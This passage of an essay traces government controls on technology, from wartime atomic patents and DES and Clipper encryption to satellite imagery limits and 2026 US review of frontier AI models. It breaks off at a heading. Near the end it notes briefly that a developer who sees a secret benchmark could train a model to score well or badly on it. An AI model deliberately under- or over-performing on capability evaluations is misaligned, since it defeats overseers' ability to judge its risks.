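Vantor, formerly Maxar, started restricting pictures of parts of the Middle East before Planet's April announcement. It said it did so under its own policies, not on government orders.

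Even a voluntary request is hard to refuse when it comes from a company's biggest customer. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* opinion article whose co-author, the analyst Ollie Ballinger, argued that the government's purchases gave its requests considerable weight. The Commerce Department also licenses these companies. The arrangement was even more convenient for officials than the one in 2001, because they did not need an exclusive contract or a cabinet secretary's finding that national security was at risk, and the press had no formal order to challenge.

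### Whether the restrictions protected anyone

A delay can protect troops, because ships, aircraft and missile launchers move and a two-week-old picture is little help in finding them. Iran would also have wanted fresh pictures to see whether its missiles had hit and whether to fire again. But anyone could have bought pictures of buildings before the war, and those would still show where the buildings were. Extending the delay beyond two weeks indefinitely therefore added less protection than the first two weeks did.

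Iran also had other sources. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported Russian help in September. Kevin O'Connell, who once ran the Commerce Department's satellite licensing office, said Chinese and other suppliers quickly offered pictures of the same places after American companies stopped.

Journalists and aid workers found it harder to replace what they had lost. Early in the war, commercial satellite images had helped reporters examine American strikes on civilian sites and show that damage to American bases was worse than the administration had admitted. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to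 Images from the Iran War* (2026). The restrictions left reporters less able to check claims about later strikes independently. They also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where protecting American troops is a less obvious justification.

In May, *The Washington Post* got around the restrictions and identified damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, as Kelevitch recounts in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (2026). The newspaper started with 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Sentinel-2 has a resolution of about 10 metres, so its images can confirm that a large building has burned but not what was parked beside it. Americans therefore learned about damage to their own bases partly from pictures that the enemy had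 chosen to release. Iran clearly had pictures of those bases by then, regardless of what American companies were withholding.

The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office declined to answer questions about the requests, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a picture is missing because of a government request, a company's own caution or an exclusive contract. New Space Economy suggests that companies publish the reason for each restriction without giving operational details. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. The *New York Times* piece warns that this could give officials even more influence over what the companies sell. But a written rule would give the press something definite to challenge in court, which the voluntary requests did not.

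## Taking the work over or supplying an official version

When the Pentagon bought the IKONOS pictures of Afghanistan, Space Imaging kept its satellite and went on selling pictures of everywhere else. American officials went further in nuclear physics, where they hired the discoverers and took ownership of their inventions, and in cryptography, where they tried to get the public to use ciphers the government had shaped.

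### Hiring the discoverers

In early 1942 Fermi and Szilard moved from Columbia to the University of Chicago, where the government was gathering its research on plutonium. Szilard's employment contract with the university's Metallurgical Laboratory made him chief physicist from May 1943 at $950 a month. It required him to follow the government's rules on disclosing information and to sign over any invention he made on the job. The contract survives in his papers alongside letters from the United States Engineer Office (1944).

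General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, did not trust Szilard. Szilard objected to the army's rule that scientists could discuss only their own part of the work, and he thought scientists should be running the project. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, and held it back only after a telegram from Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. According to the Department of Energy, security officials recommended ending the surveillance of Szilard in June 1943 because it had found nothing. Groves refused, arguing that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information.

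Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb while Groves was watching a different refugee. Hiring outsiders had kept their results out of the journals, but it had also given a spy access to other scientists' results.

### A patent on everything

In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to use patents to control the atomic bomb project as far as possible. Officials worried that a private inventor or a foreigner might otherwise file first and decide who could use the technology. The historian Alex Wellerstein told a radio programme carried by WVIA (2008) that the government wanted a patent monopoly on "an entire brand new industry".

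The official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the atomic bomb project, describes how the government gained control of patent rights to its contractors' inventions. Under the usual research contract, a company could patent what it invented and give the government a licence for military use. Officials replaced this with a clause that let the government decide who owned each invention, and renegotiated older contracts so that the clause applied from the day those contracts began. By the end of 1946, the patent staff had recorded 5,600 inventions and were overseeing 2,424 contracts.

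Scientists at Los Alamos had to keep workbooks that could serve as legal evidence and, before leaving, declare that they had recorded all their inventions. The government filed its patent applications in secret, and the Patent Office did not examine them until officials declassified them. Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* traces one application, for a method of checking nickel for corrosion, that was filed in 1945 and granted in 2004.

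The project's chief patent lawyer, Captain Robert Lavender, had conflicting duties. He filed the government's own applications, and his office also advised on which private applications to make secret. He could have copied ideas from a rival's application into one of the government's. The official history says he and his staff avoided this by leaving private applications to separate technical aides, and that they followed this rule scrupulously, but outsiders had no way to check.

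### What Szilard got

The new contracts did not cover inventions scientists had made before the government began paying them. On 4 December 1942, two days after the Chicago reactor first ran, an official asked Szilard to file for a patent on the chain reaction. Szilard first wanted to know what the government would do about ideas that predated its support. He hoped owning them would give him more say in how the project was run. Groves told him to sign over his rights or leave, and Szilard decided he would have even less influence if he left.

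Szilard sold his patent rights to the US government on 1 December 1943 for $15,417.60, about 16 months of his salary. The contract names only one patent application, for a way of testing whether graphite was pure enough for a reactor, which he had worked out with Fermi, but the Atomic Energy Commission later said the payment covered several inventions made before November 1940. According to a biography cited in Turchetti's *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (2006), Szilard had asked only for his expenses and a token dollar, though he insisted that the chain reaction was worth much more.

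When Szilard raised the matter again after the war, the commission replied that the negotiations had been long and that he had had his own lawyer. Both points were true, but the lawyer could do little for him because Szilard was not free to show the inventions to another buyer, and his only buyer could remove him from the work.

### The monopoly of 1946

According to *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear work from the army to a five-member civilian commission and kept it under government control. Private companies could not own fissionable material, such as plutonium, or the plants that made it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making such material or atomic weapons. The commission could buy or seize existing patents of this kind, but it had to compensate the owners.

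Opponents in Congress called the patent section "Soviet", and its defenders answered that it would prevent private monopolies. Two advisers who had helped draft the law described it with some pride as "a socialist island" in a private economy.

Fermi's group had to wait for compensation. In Rome in 1934, the group had discovered that paraffin wax and other hydrogen-rich substances slow neutrons, which makes atoms more likely to capture them. It received an American patent on the process in 1940, and the wartime reactors relied on slow neutrons. In October 1945 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, and the group's agent, Gabriello Giannini, agreed on a payment of about $900,000. The government had not made the payment when the new Atomic Energy Commission took over, and the commission did not finish its rules for claims until June 1948.

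Giannini then asked for $1 million plus $100,000 a year until the patent expired, or $1.9 million in all. Bennett Boskey, a lawyer for the commission, replied that the process was not essential to making fissionable material. He added that the peace treaty with Italy weakened the claims of those who were still Italian citizens, and that Fermi had a conflict of interest because he sat on the commission's advisory committee. In August 1950 Giannini and the group's lawyer sued for $10 million, a figure Giannini admitted was meant to interest the press. Less than a month later one of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union.

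The group settled for $300,000 in 1953, about $28,000 each after tax. Turchetti thinks the defection badly weakened their position, which seems right, but it had never been strong. Lavender had told senators in 1946 that an inventor could turn down the government's offer and sue, but could not get the facts about secret equipment he needed to prove his case.

### The French reactor patents

The French physicists also had a claim. In 1939 Joliot-Curie's team applied for patents on a reactor that used heavy water to slow the neutrons, and on ways of controlling it, including neutron-absorbing rods. The applications reached the US Patent Office, and in March 1942 Bush asked the commissioner of patents what to do about them. Granting them would publish the idea of a reactor and give foreigners rights over it, but contesting them might mean discussing the subject in court. The commissioner suggested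 a secrecy order, which postponed the decision.

The French patent applications came up again after the war, and in 1959 an American appeals court rejected them because they did not explain well enough how to build a working reactor. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *This Week in Nuclear History* calls this a bit unfair, since the judges were assessing a 1939 description after real reactors had been built. Without the secrecy order, the Patent Office would probably have judged the applications before there was a reactor to compare them with.

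| Inventors | Invention | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Work on chain reactions before November 1940 | $15,417.60 in 1943 |
| Fermi's group | Slowing neutrons | $300,000 in 1953, shared |
| Glenn Seaborg and three colleagues | Making and purifying plutonium | $100,000 each in 1955 |
| Joliot-Curie's team, in the United States | Reactor | Nothing |
| Halban and Kowarski, in Britain | Their share of the French patents | More than double their salaries, and a promised 14 per cent of profits |

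Seaborg's team did well partly because they had done most of their work before getting a government contract. Britain offered more generous terms because it wanted the French patents for its own nuclear industry after the war.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended part of the government's monopoly. Companies could now own and run reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Officials also declassified information useful to industry and released some of the wartime patents. In May 1955 the commission sent Szilard a copy of the patent on the reactor he had designed with Fermi.

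### KMS Fusion

The commission still decided what was secret, as Keith Brueckner, a physicist in San Diego, and Keeve Siegel, an entrepreneur, found out in 1969.

They wanted to make energy by fusion, in which light atoms join together. A laser heats the surface of a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel, the surface blows outwards, and the recoil crushes the rest until its atoms fuse. A hydrogen bomb also crushes its fuel, using X-rays from an atomic explosion. A classification bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission (1969) therefore treated heating a pellet with a focused beam as unclassified, but compressing one in roughly this way as secret.

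Brueckner told Wellerstein (2008), in *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, that he had set up a computer simulation under a government contract to study heating, and was surprised to see the pellet implode. If so, his research became secret in the middle of a calculation. But he had also consulted at Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and he conceded that this had probably influenced his designs.

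In October 1969 Brueckner told the government what he had found, and officials ordered him and Siegel to stop. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), based on a talk by Wellerstein, reports that when the two persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, eventually let them continue. Brueckner remembered the commission as strict but fair and said the delay lasted a few months. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

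The commission's own laboratory at Livermore had been working on laser fusion since 1960. In May 1972, after Siegel complained to newspapers that the government was silencing his company, officials let John Nuckolls of Livermore describe the idea at a public conference. His paper appeared in *Nature* in September. Brueckner was upset because secrecy had kept him from publishing some of the same points. Anyone could now enter the field, and the company lost much of its lead.

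KMS Fusion still produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, on 1 May 1974, using only private money. But Brueckner had calculated that about a thousand joules of laser energy would ignite a pellet, and his estimate was too low by a factor of about a thousand. In December 2022, Livermore first got more energy out of a pellet than its lasers had delivered, using about two million joules of laser energy.

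Siegel suffered a fatal stroke in 1975 while asking a congressional committee for support. By then KMS Fusion was taking government contracts, which brought it about $22 million through February 1978. Elmer Staats, the government's chief auditor, reviewed the contracts in *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser Fusion Program* (1978). The national laboratories were to prove that laser fusion worked, while KMS Fusion made pellets and ran smaller supporting experiments. The government had in effect absorbed its competitor, though the cost of lasers contributed more to this than the stop order did.

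### An official cipher that people used

The government had no comparable hold over cryptographers, who needed little more than a computer, but it could offer a cipher of its own. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Federal agencies would have to use it for sensitive but unclassified data, and the bureau recommended it to businesses. IBM had developed the cipher, and the NSA advised on changes.

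The shortened key made critics suspect that the NSA had also hidden a weakness in the design. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), some of the agency's suggestions strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. Few people outside the agency knew about this technique in the 1970s. The shortened key still left DES open to anyone who could afford enough computing power to try every key.

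The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the NSA had helped to create, became a commercial success. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. The agency then announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and would promote hardware with secret designs that would not work with them. Banks had spent heavily on DES and objected to the cost of replacing it. In 1987 Congress gave responsibility for civilian standards to the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which renewed DES in 1988 and again in 1993.

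### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. Officials feared that a mass market for such devices would defeat court-approved wiretaps. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, a chip called Clipper that used a secret NSA cipher, Skipjack. Its keys were 80 bits long, so there were about 17 million times as many of them as in DES. But the government would also be able to recover the key to any call, an arrangement called *key escrow*. It worked like this:

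1. The manufacturer gave every chip a serial number and a permanent key. Officials split each key into two shares and gave one to NIST and the other to an office in the Treasury. Each bit of the key was 1 where the shares differed and 0 where they matched, so 1011 and 0110 would combine to make 1101. Neither share revealed anything without the other.
2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a new key for that call.
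3. Each chip locked a copy of the call's key with its own permanent key. It sent this copy down the line with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering. It encrypted the whole package with another key, which was the same in every chip.
4. The receiving chip tested the checksum, and would not decrypt the call if it was wrong.
5. Police with a warrant could record the call, open the package and read the serial number. They would take the number to the two offices, combine the shares and unlock the key to the call.

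Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a prototype device that used the same system and found a way round it in 1994. The receiving chip checked only the package's 16-bit checksum, not whether the package held the real key. Because there are only 65,536 possible checksums, a user could feed random packages to his own chip until one passed, after about 65,536 attempts on average, and send that one instead. Skipjack would still protect the message, but police who opened the package would find a useless key. The search was too slow to be convenient at the start of a phone call, but the delay would matter much less for email or stored files.

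Blaze's trick was embarrassing, but criminals could more easily encrypt a message with another program before it reached the chip. The standard was voluntary, and PGP had been free since 1991. Supporters could reasonably reply that many criminals are careless and would use whatever came with the phone, but that depended on Clipper becoming the usual choice.

Almost all the written comments that NIST received opposed the Clipper standard, but NIST adopted it in February 1994. AT&T put Clipper into its phone, but few people outside government bought one. In 1995 officials began discussing key escrow for software as well, with easier export licences as the incentive.

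### Why physicists signed and customers did not

Building a reactor during the war required tons of pure graphite and uranium, which only the government could afford. Most of the physicists also wanted to succeed before Germany did. Szilard disliked Groves's terms, but he had spent years asking for someone to take the work seriously, and refusing would have excluded him from it. Secrecy then made it hard for him and Fermi's group to find out what their inventions were worth.

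Someone shopping for an encrypted phone in 1994 could avoid Clipper by buying another product or none at all. Clipper offered a stronger cipher than DES, but its main new feature helped the police rather than the owner. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. Buyers also had to trust Clipper's secret cipher, Skipjack, which only people approved by the government could examine.

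Banks had accepted DES despite its short key and their suspicions of the NSA. The cipher was public, many companies could build it into their products, and nobody else held a copy of the customer's key. An official product could therefore succeed in an open market if it offered something buyers wanted. It could also succeed where the government was the buyer. In 1995 the government specified 750,000 encryption devices for the Defense Department's message system. The devices were based on a card called Fortezza, which used the Skipjack cipher.

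Officials could have tried to make Clipper compulsory by banning other ciphers, but they would have needed a law from Congress, which had already taken control of civilian standards away from the NSA. Americans would also have had to give up programs they were already using. The Manhattan Project didn't face this second obstacle because it had recruited its physicists before any reactor existed.

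## Judging whether a control worked

Officials rarely expect a control to last forever. By 1996 senior American intelligence officials accepted that encryption would gradually reduce what they could intercept. According to the National Research Council, they used the export rules to delay its spread and to find out what American companies were developing. A fair test of such a control is how long it delays an adversary from getting the capability, and what everyone else loses in the meantime. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, so a critic needs a comparison, such as similar inventions that officials considered restricting but did not.

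### Eleven thousand secret patents

The best comparison of this kind comes from the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Daniel Gross, 2022) studies the roughly 11,200 patent applications that the US government made secret during the war, about one in 25 filed. On 30 November 1945 the Patent Office lifted nearly all the secrecy orders. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

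Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. He measured a patent's importance by how many later patents cited it. Secret patents eventually received about one and a half times as many citations as a typical patent from the same field and year.

The mass release let Gross avoid this problem. An application filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year, and looked at how the gap changed between 1940 and 1945. He also tracked 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed but decided not to make secret. Those patents did not show the same pattern, which is evidence that the results were not explained by the review itself or by the kind of invention that attracted it.

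The effect appeared among inventors who had no wartime research contract with the government. Their secret patents from 1940 were about 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents ever to be cited. Among patents from 1945, the secret ones were more likely to be cited, as one would expect of better inventions that had spent little time in secret. The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and later inventors cited both groups at similar rates. Gross therefore thinks that secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions, but that the original ideas were not permanently forgotten.

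Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. When the share of a company's wartime patent applications in a field that were made secret was 10 percentage points higher, its chance of patenting anything in that field in 1946–1950 fell by about 2.7 points. For companies with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the fall was about 6.7 points, and some of the effect lasted until 1960. Government research contractors showed no clear effect, perhaps because they still had a customer. Some companies may have kept inventing but held the results as trade secrets. Gross doubts that this explains much, because large companies could have done so more easily, yet the effect on them was weaker.

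To see whether secret inventions reached the market, he searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949. The search covered only one company, and a rival product may have served the same customers, so it is weaker evidence than the citations.

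Gross used a similar method to test whether the orders had kept the inventions secret. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed from 1940 to 1945 and tracked their use in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Use of the stems from secret patents rose no faster than use of the others until 1945, when it jumped. That suggests the inventions stayed out of print until the government released them. But the government was classifying its own research during the same years, so the jump can't show how much the patent orders added to the secrecy. It also can't show what Germany or Japan had learned from spies or worked out for themselves.

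The total damage is uncertain too. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war, and Gross could not reliably tell how they would have grown without the orders. Any damage today is probably much smaller, since the Patent Office received 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015 and issued only 1,171 orders, or about one per 5,000 applications.

### Counting foreign ciphers

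The usual test for export controls is *foreign availability*, meaning whether a customer can get the same capability from suppliers outside the controlling government's reach. Congress first recommended in 1969 that officials consider it when they license exports, according to the National Research Council's history. By the mid-1990s the law required the Commerce Department to consider it, but did not require the State Department to, even though the State Department controlled exports of most strong encryption.

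Critics of the encryption rules set out to show how much encryption was available. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated a survey begun in 1993. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar tried to repeat the survey 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016).

| Encryption products from | December 1997 | May 1999 | February 2016 |
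|---|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the United States | 656 | 805 | 546 |
| United Kingdom | 119 | 139 | 54 |
| Germany | 76 | 104 | 112 |
| Japan | 6 | 18 | 9 |

At least 167 of the products in the 1999 survey used ciphers with longer keys than DES, the American standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls, partly funded that survey. The 2016 survey also found 304 American products, 47 Canadian, 41 French and 33 Swedish. Both teams expected to have missed some products, so these figures are minimums.

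The lower foreign total in 2016 doesn't mean encryption had become harder to get. Very few of the 1999 products were still around, and Schneier and colleagues suggest fewer products were needed because anyone could now download the same software from anywhere. The 2016 survey also can't show what effect the old export rules had, because the United States had relaxed them in 2000. It was meant to show that careful criminals could easily switch to foreign products if American ones had to include a way in for the police.

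Counting products also ignores differences in their quality. The National Research Council read the manuals and brochures of several foreign products and found serious flaws. One British program accepted keys made of letters and digits, ignored the difference between capital and small letters, and only advised against using fewer than six characters. Six such characters allow about 2.2 billion keys (36⁶). The 40-bit keys that American companies could easily export allowed 1.1 trillion, about 500 times as many. A customer who bought the British program to avoid weak American encryption could have ended up with weaker encryption.

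American products were not reliably better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography took less than two hours to open the protected files of four of eight popular American programs. Hoffman and colleagues, whose team had obtained many of the foreign products, thought American and foreign products were comparable in quality on average. The flaws therefore don't justify the controls, but they do show that a "strong encryption" label was poor evidence that a product provided it.

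### The verdict of 1996

Officials could also reply that they cared about how many people used encryption, and that a program nobody installed did little harm to intelligence gathering. The National Research Council largely agreed, finding that export controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. Separate encryption programs were less convenient, so fewer people used them.

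The committee also saw merit in the critics' case. Major powers made their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect. Americans could legally buy any cipher they liked but did not use encryption much either, which might suggest that most people weren't interested.

But Americans are a poor comparison group, because the export rules affected them too. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product and often sold the weaker one everywhere. Netscape offered boxed copies of its web browser with strong encryption, but its download site had only the exportable version because foreigners could reach it. Most Americans took the download because it was easier. The committee concluded that both the controls and a lack of interest had probably kept use low, but did not try to estimate how much each contributed.

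The cost was even harder to estimate. Estimates of the affected market ran from several hundred million dollars a year, counting only products sold purely for security, to many tens of billions, counting everything that might include encryption. If the rules cost companies a tenth of that market, the annual loss was between tens of millions and several billion dollars. An official who valued the intelligence at $1 billion a year would therefore consider the controls worthwhile only if the loss fell toward the low end of that range.

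Lost sales are hard to count because a customer who turns down an American product may also dislike its price, and a customer who expects a long wait for a licence may never approach an American company. The export rules also did harm beyond lost sales. Intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files at one multinational's customer support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it difficult to install there because the office belonged to a Chinese company.

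The committee recommended gradually relaxing the controls without abolishing them, and letting companies export DES easily. This was sensible because the controls had some effect and their costs were likely to grow with the market.

### Satellite sales

There seems to be no comparable estimate of how much business American satellite companies lost because of licence limits. Thompson argues that policy disputes often hampered the government's efforts to build up the industry, but that is not a measure of market share. The American government has also been such a large customer that its purchases could hide losses elsewhere.

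The limit on pictures of Israel might allow a better test. A researcher could compare how sales of those pictures changed after the Commerce Department relaxed the limit in 2020 with how sales changed for pictures of places that had no special limit. The companies would have to release their sales records, and the result would cover only a small part of their business. The licence tiers introduced the same year are based on a simpler judgement about what foreign companies can already offer.

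### Signs that a control is failing

Officials cannot wait decades for a study like Gross's, so they rely on rougher signs. The clearest is a foreign company winning customers by selling what domestic companies can't. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. A US government advisory panel, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the rules had helped it win other business as well. This is better evidence than a count of products because customers had switched.

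Work can also move abroad. An American company could legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and sell the result. RSA Data Security, which sold the RSA cipher, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to pay Chinese scientists to develop encryption software. A large American bank told the National Research Council that one American working on its software in England might bring the whole program under American export rules, so the bank had a reason to keep Americans off such projects. The encryption company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014, but the main export restrictions had been lifted by then, so the move is better evidence of how easily a small software company can relocate than of the restrictions' effects.

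Exceptions are harder to interpret. Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department. Officials then began letting distributors supply many customers under one licence, and in 1992 they moved mass-market software with 40-bit keys to the Commerce Department's easier rules. In 1996 they stopped requiring travellers to get a licence for encryption on their own computers, a change that had taken two years and merely removed a nuisance. Officials also let banks use strong encryption for money transfers to protect the financial system. An exception can therefore mean that officials have worked out whom they don't need to restrict.

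Exceptions to a control are a worse sign when officials grant them to the people it was supposed to stop. When the US government relaxed its encryption export controls in January 2000, it kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Those were the buyers whose messages intelligence agencies most wanted to read.

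It is also awkward for a government to buy from the foreign companies its rules have helped. In 1999 Data Fellows, a Finnish company, listed NASA and the US Air Force among its customers. Baltimore Technologies, based in London, listed NIST, the agency that had adopted the Clipper standard. But the lists don't show what each customer bought, and Data Fellows also sold anti-virus software.

### Successes that nobody sees

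Most of these signs favour the critics, because companies can complain to Congress about lost contracts, while intelligence agencies have to keep quiet about the badly encrypted messages they read. Supporters of the 1990s controls pointed out that a significant share of the messages intercepted around the world was still unencrypted, but outsiders could not check how useful those messages were. Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee were cleared to see secret material, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably well without it. Their conclusion is some reassurance that the secret evidence would not have changed the overall picture.

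Some of the harm a control does is just as hard to see. When secrecy around one invention keeps people from thinking of another, nobody complains about the missing invention, and Gross could detect such losses only by comparing thousands of patents. Closer study can also show that an apparent success was not one, as happened with the graphite measurement that physicists withheld in 1940.

Inman later thought that strong encryption had spread more slowly than he had feared. This may mean that the danger was never as great as the NSA thought and that the restrictions were unnecessary. But a reader commenting on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014) argues that the export rules themselves held back demand by making companies pay for separate versions of their products. If so, the controls were partly responsible for the slow spread that reassured Inman.

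A small benefit can justify a control that does little harm. The National Research Council found no apparent long-term harm to academic research from the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers. The export rules did far more harm, so their supporters needed to show a larger benefit.

A delay of a few years can justify a control with serious drawbacks if the danger will pass in that time. Wartime secrecy orders delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years, which covered much of the fighting. The danger that the encryption controls addressed had no such end date, so the delay was useful only as long as intelligence agencies could read the messages or were finding other ways to get the same information.

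## How the United States handled frontier AI in 2026

Between March and August 2026, American officials blacklisted an AI company, ordered it to get export licences for two of its products, asked a competitor to hold back a new release, and wrote rules for reviewing others. They were dealing with *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. Officials had taken more than twenty years to try a similar range of methods on encryption.

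### A model that finds software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding flaws in software. An attacker can use some flaws to read private files or take over a computer. The most dangerous are *zero-days*, which the software's maker hasn't discovered and so has had no time to fix. A model that finds zero-days helps whichever side gets to use it first, defenders or attackers.

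Anthropic decided against a general release. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. Many people depend on these companies' software and networks, so fixing a flaw in them protects many users.

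Anthropic found it hard to limit access to Mythos, even though it wanted to. It was soon investigating a report that someone had gained access to the model without permission through a supplier's systems. OpenAI, its main American competitor, then released a cybersecurity model to vetted security teams, so Anthropic's caution could not keep such abilities rare for long. Worries about Mythos also seem to have sped up White House discussions about reviewing new models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*.

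### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic was already suing the government when it announced Mythos. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) traces the lawsuit to a disagreement over how the armed forces could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

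In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon told Anthropic it had designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. No American company had received the label before, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown. The administration also told agencies across the government to stop using Anthropic's technology.

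There is a case for the Pentagon's position on the contract, since elected officials and courts, rather than suppliers, normally decide what the armed forces may do. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The designation went much further by threatening Anthropic's business with every other contractor that worked for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March. A judge in California blocked the wider ban, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the Pentagon's designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and promised to hear the case quickly. In late August another ruling went against the Pentagon. Axios expected the government to appeal, and a designation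 under a different statute was still before the Washington court.

### Executive Order 14409

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had been evaluating models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes this arrangement and the executive order that partly displaced it.

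President Trump was due to sign the order in late May, with technology executives invited to the Oval Office. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The most prominent objection was that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. Some also feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the government's maximum time with a new model from the draft's 90 days to 30.

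White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, lays out a process for developers who choose to take part:

1. A developer asks officials whether a model it is building counts as a *covered frontier model*. Officials compare the model's ability to attack and defend computer systems with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting other officials.
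2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The two sides agree on terms to protect the developer's secrets.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.
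4. The developer releases the model more widely when it decides to.

The order gave officials until 1 August to work out the details. It also told them to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share newly discovered flaws and coordinate repairs. Officials were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The order directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

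The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that is very good at helping someone design a pathogen could still fall outside the definition if its cyber capabilities were mediocre.

Trump presented the order as a way to strengthen security without "overly burdensome regulation". Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as continuing the approach of the Biden administration, which had secured voluntary testing commitments from AI companies in 2023. Some commentators welcomed the restraint, some feared stricter rules would follow, and others thought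 a voluntary system was too weak for the danger.

Officials had a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer who has seen the test questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed test of hacking ability would also help hackers. Tillipman accepts this but objects to keeping the threshold secret as well, since a company can't challenge a decision if it doesn't know the standard. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common standard and the NSA supply the classified details in an annex. But a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order.

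### How buying could make the review compulsory

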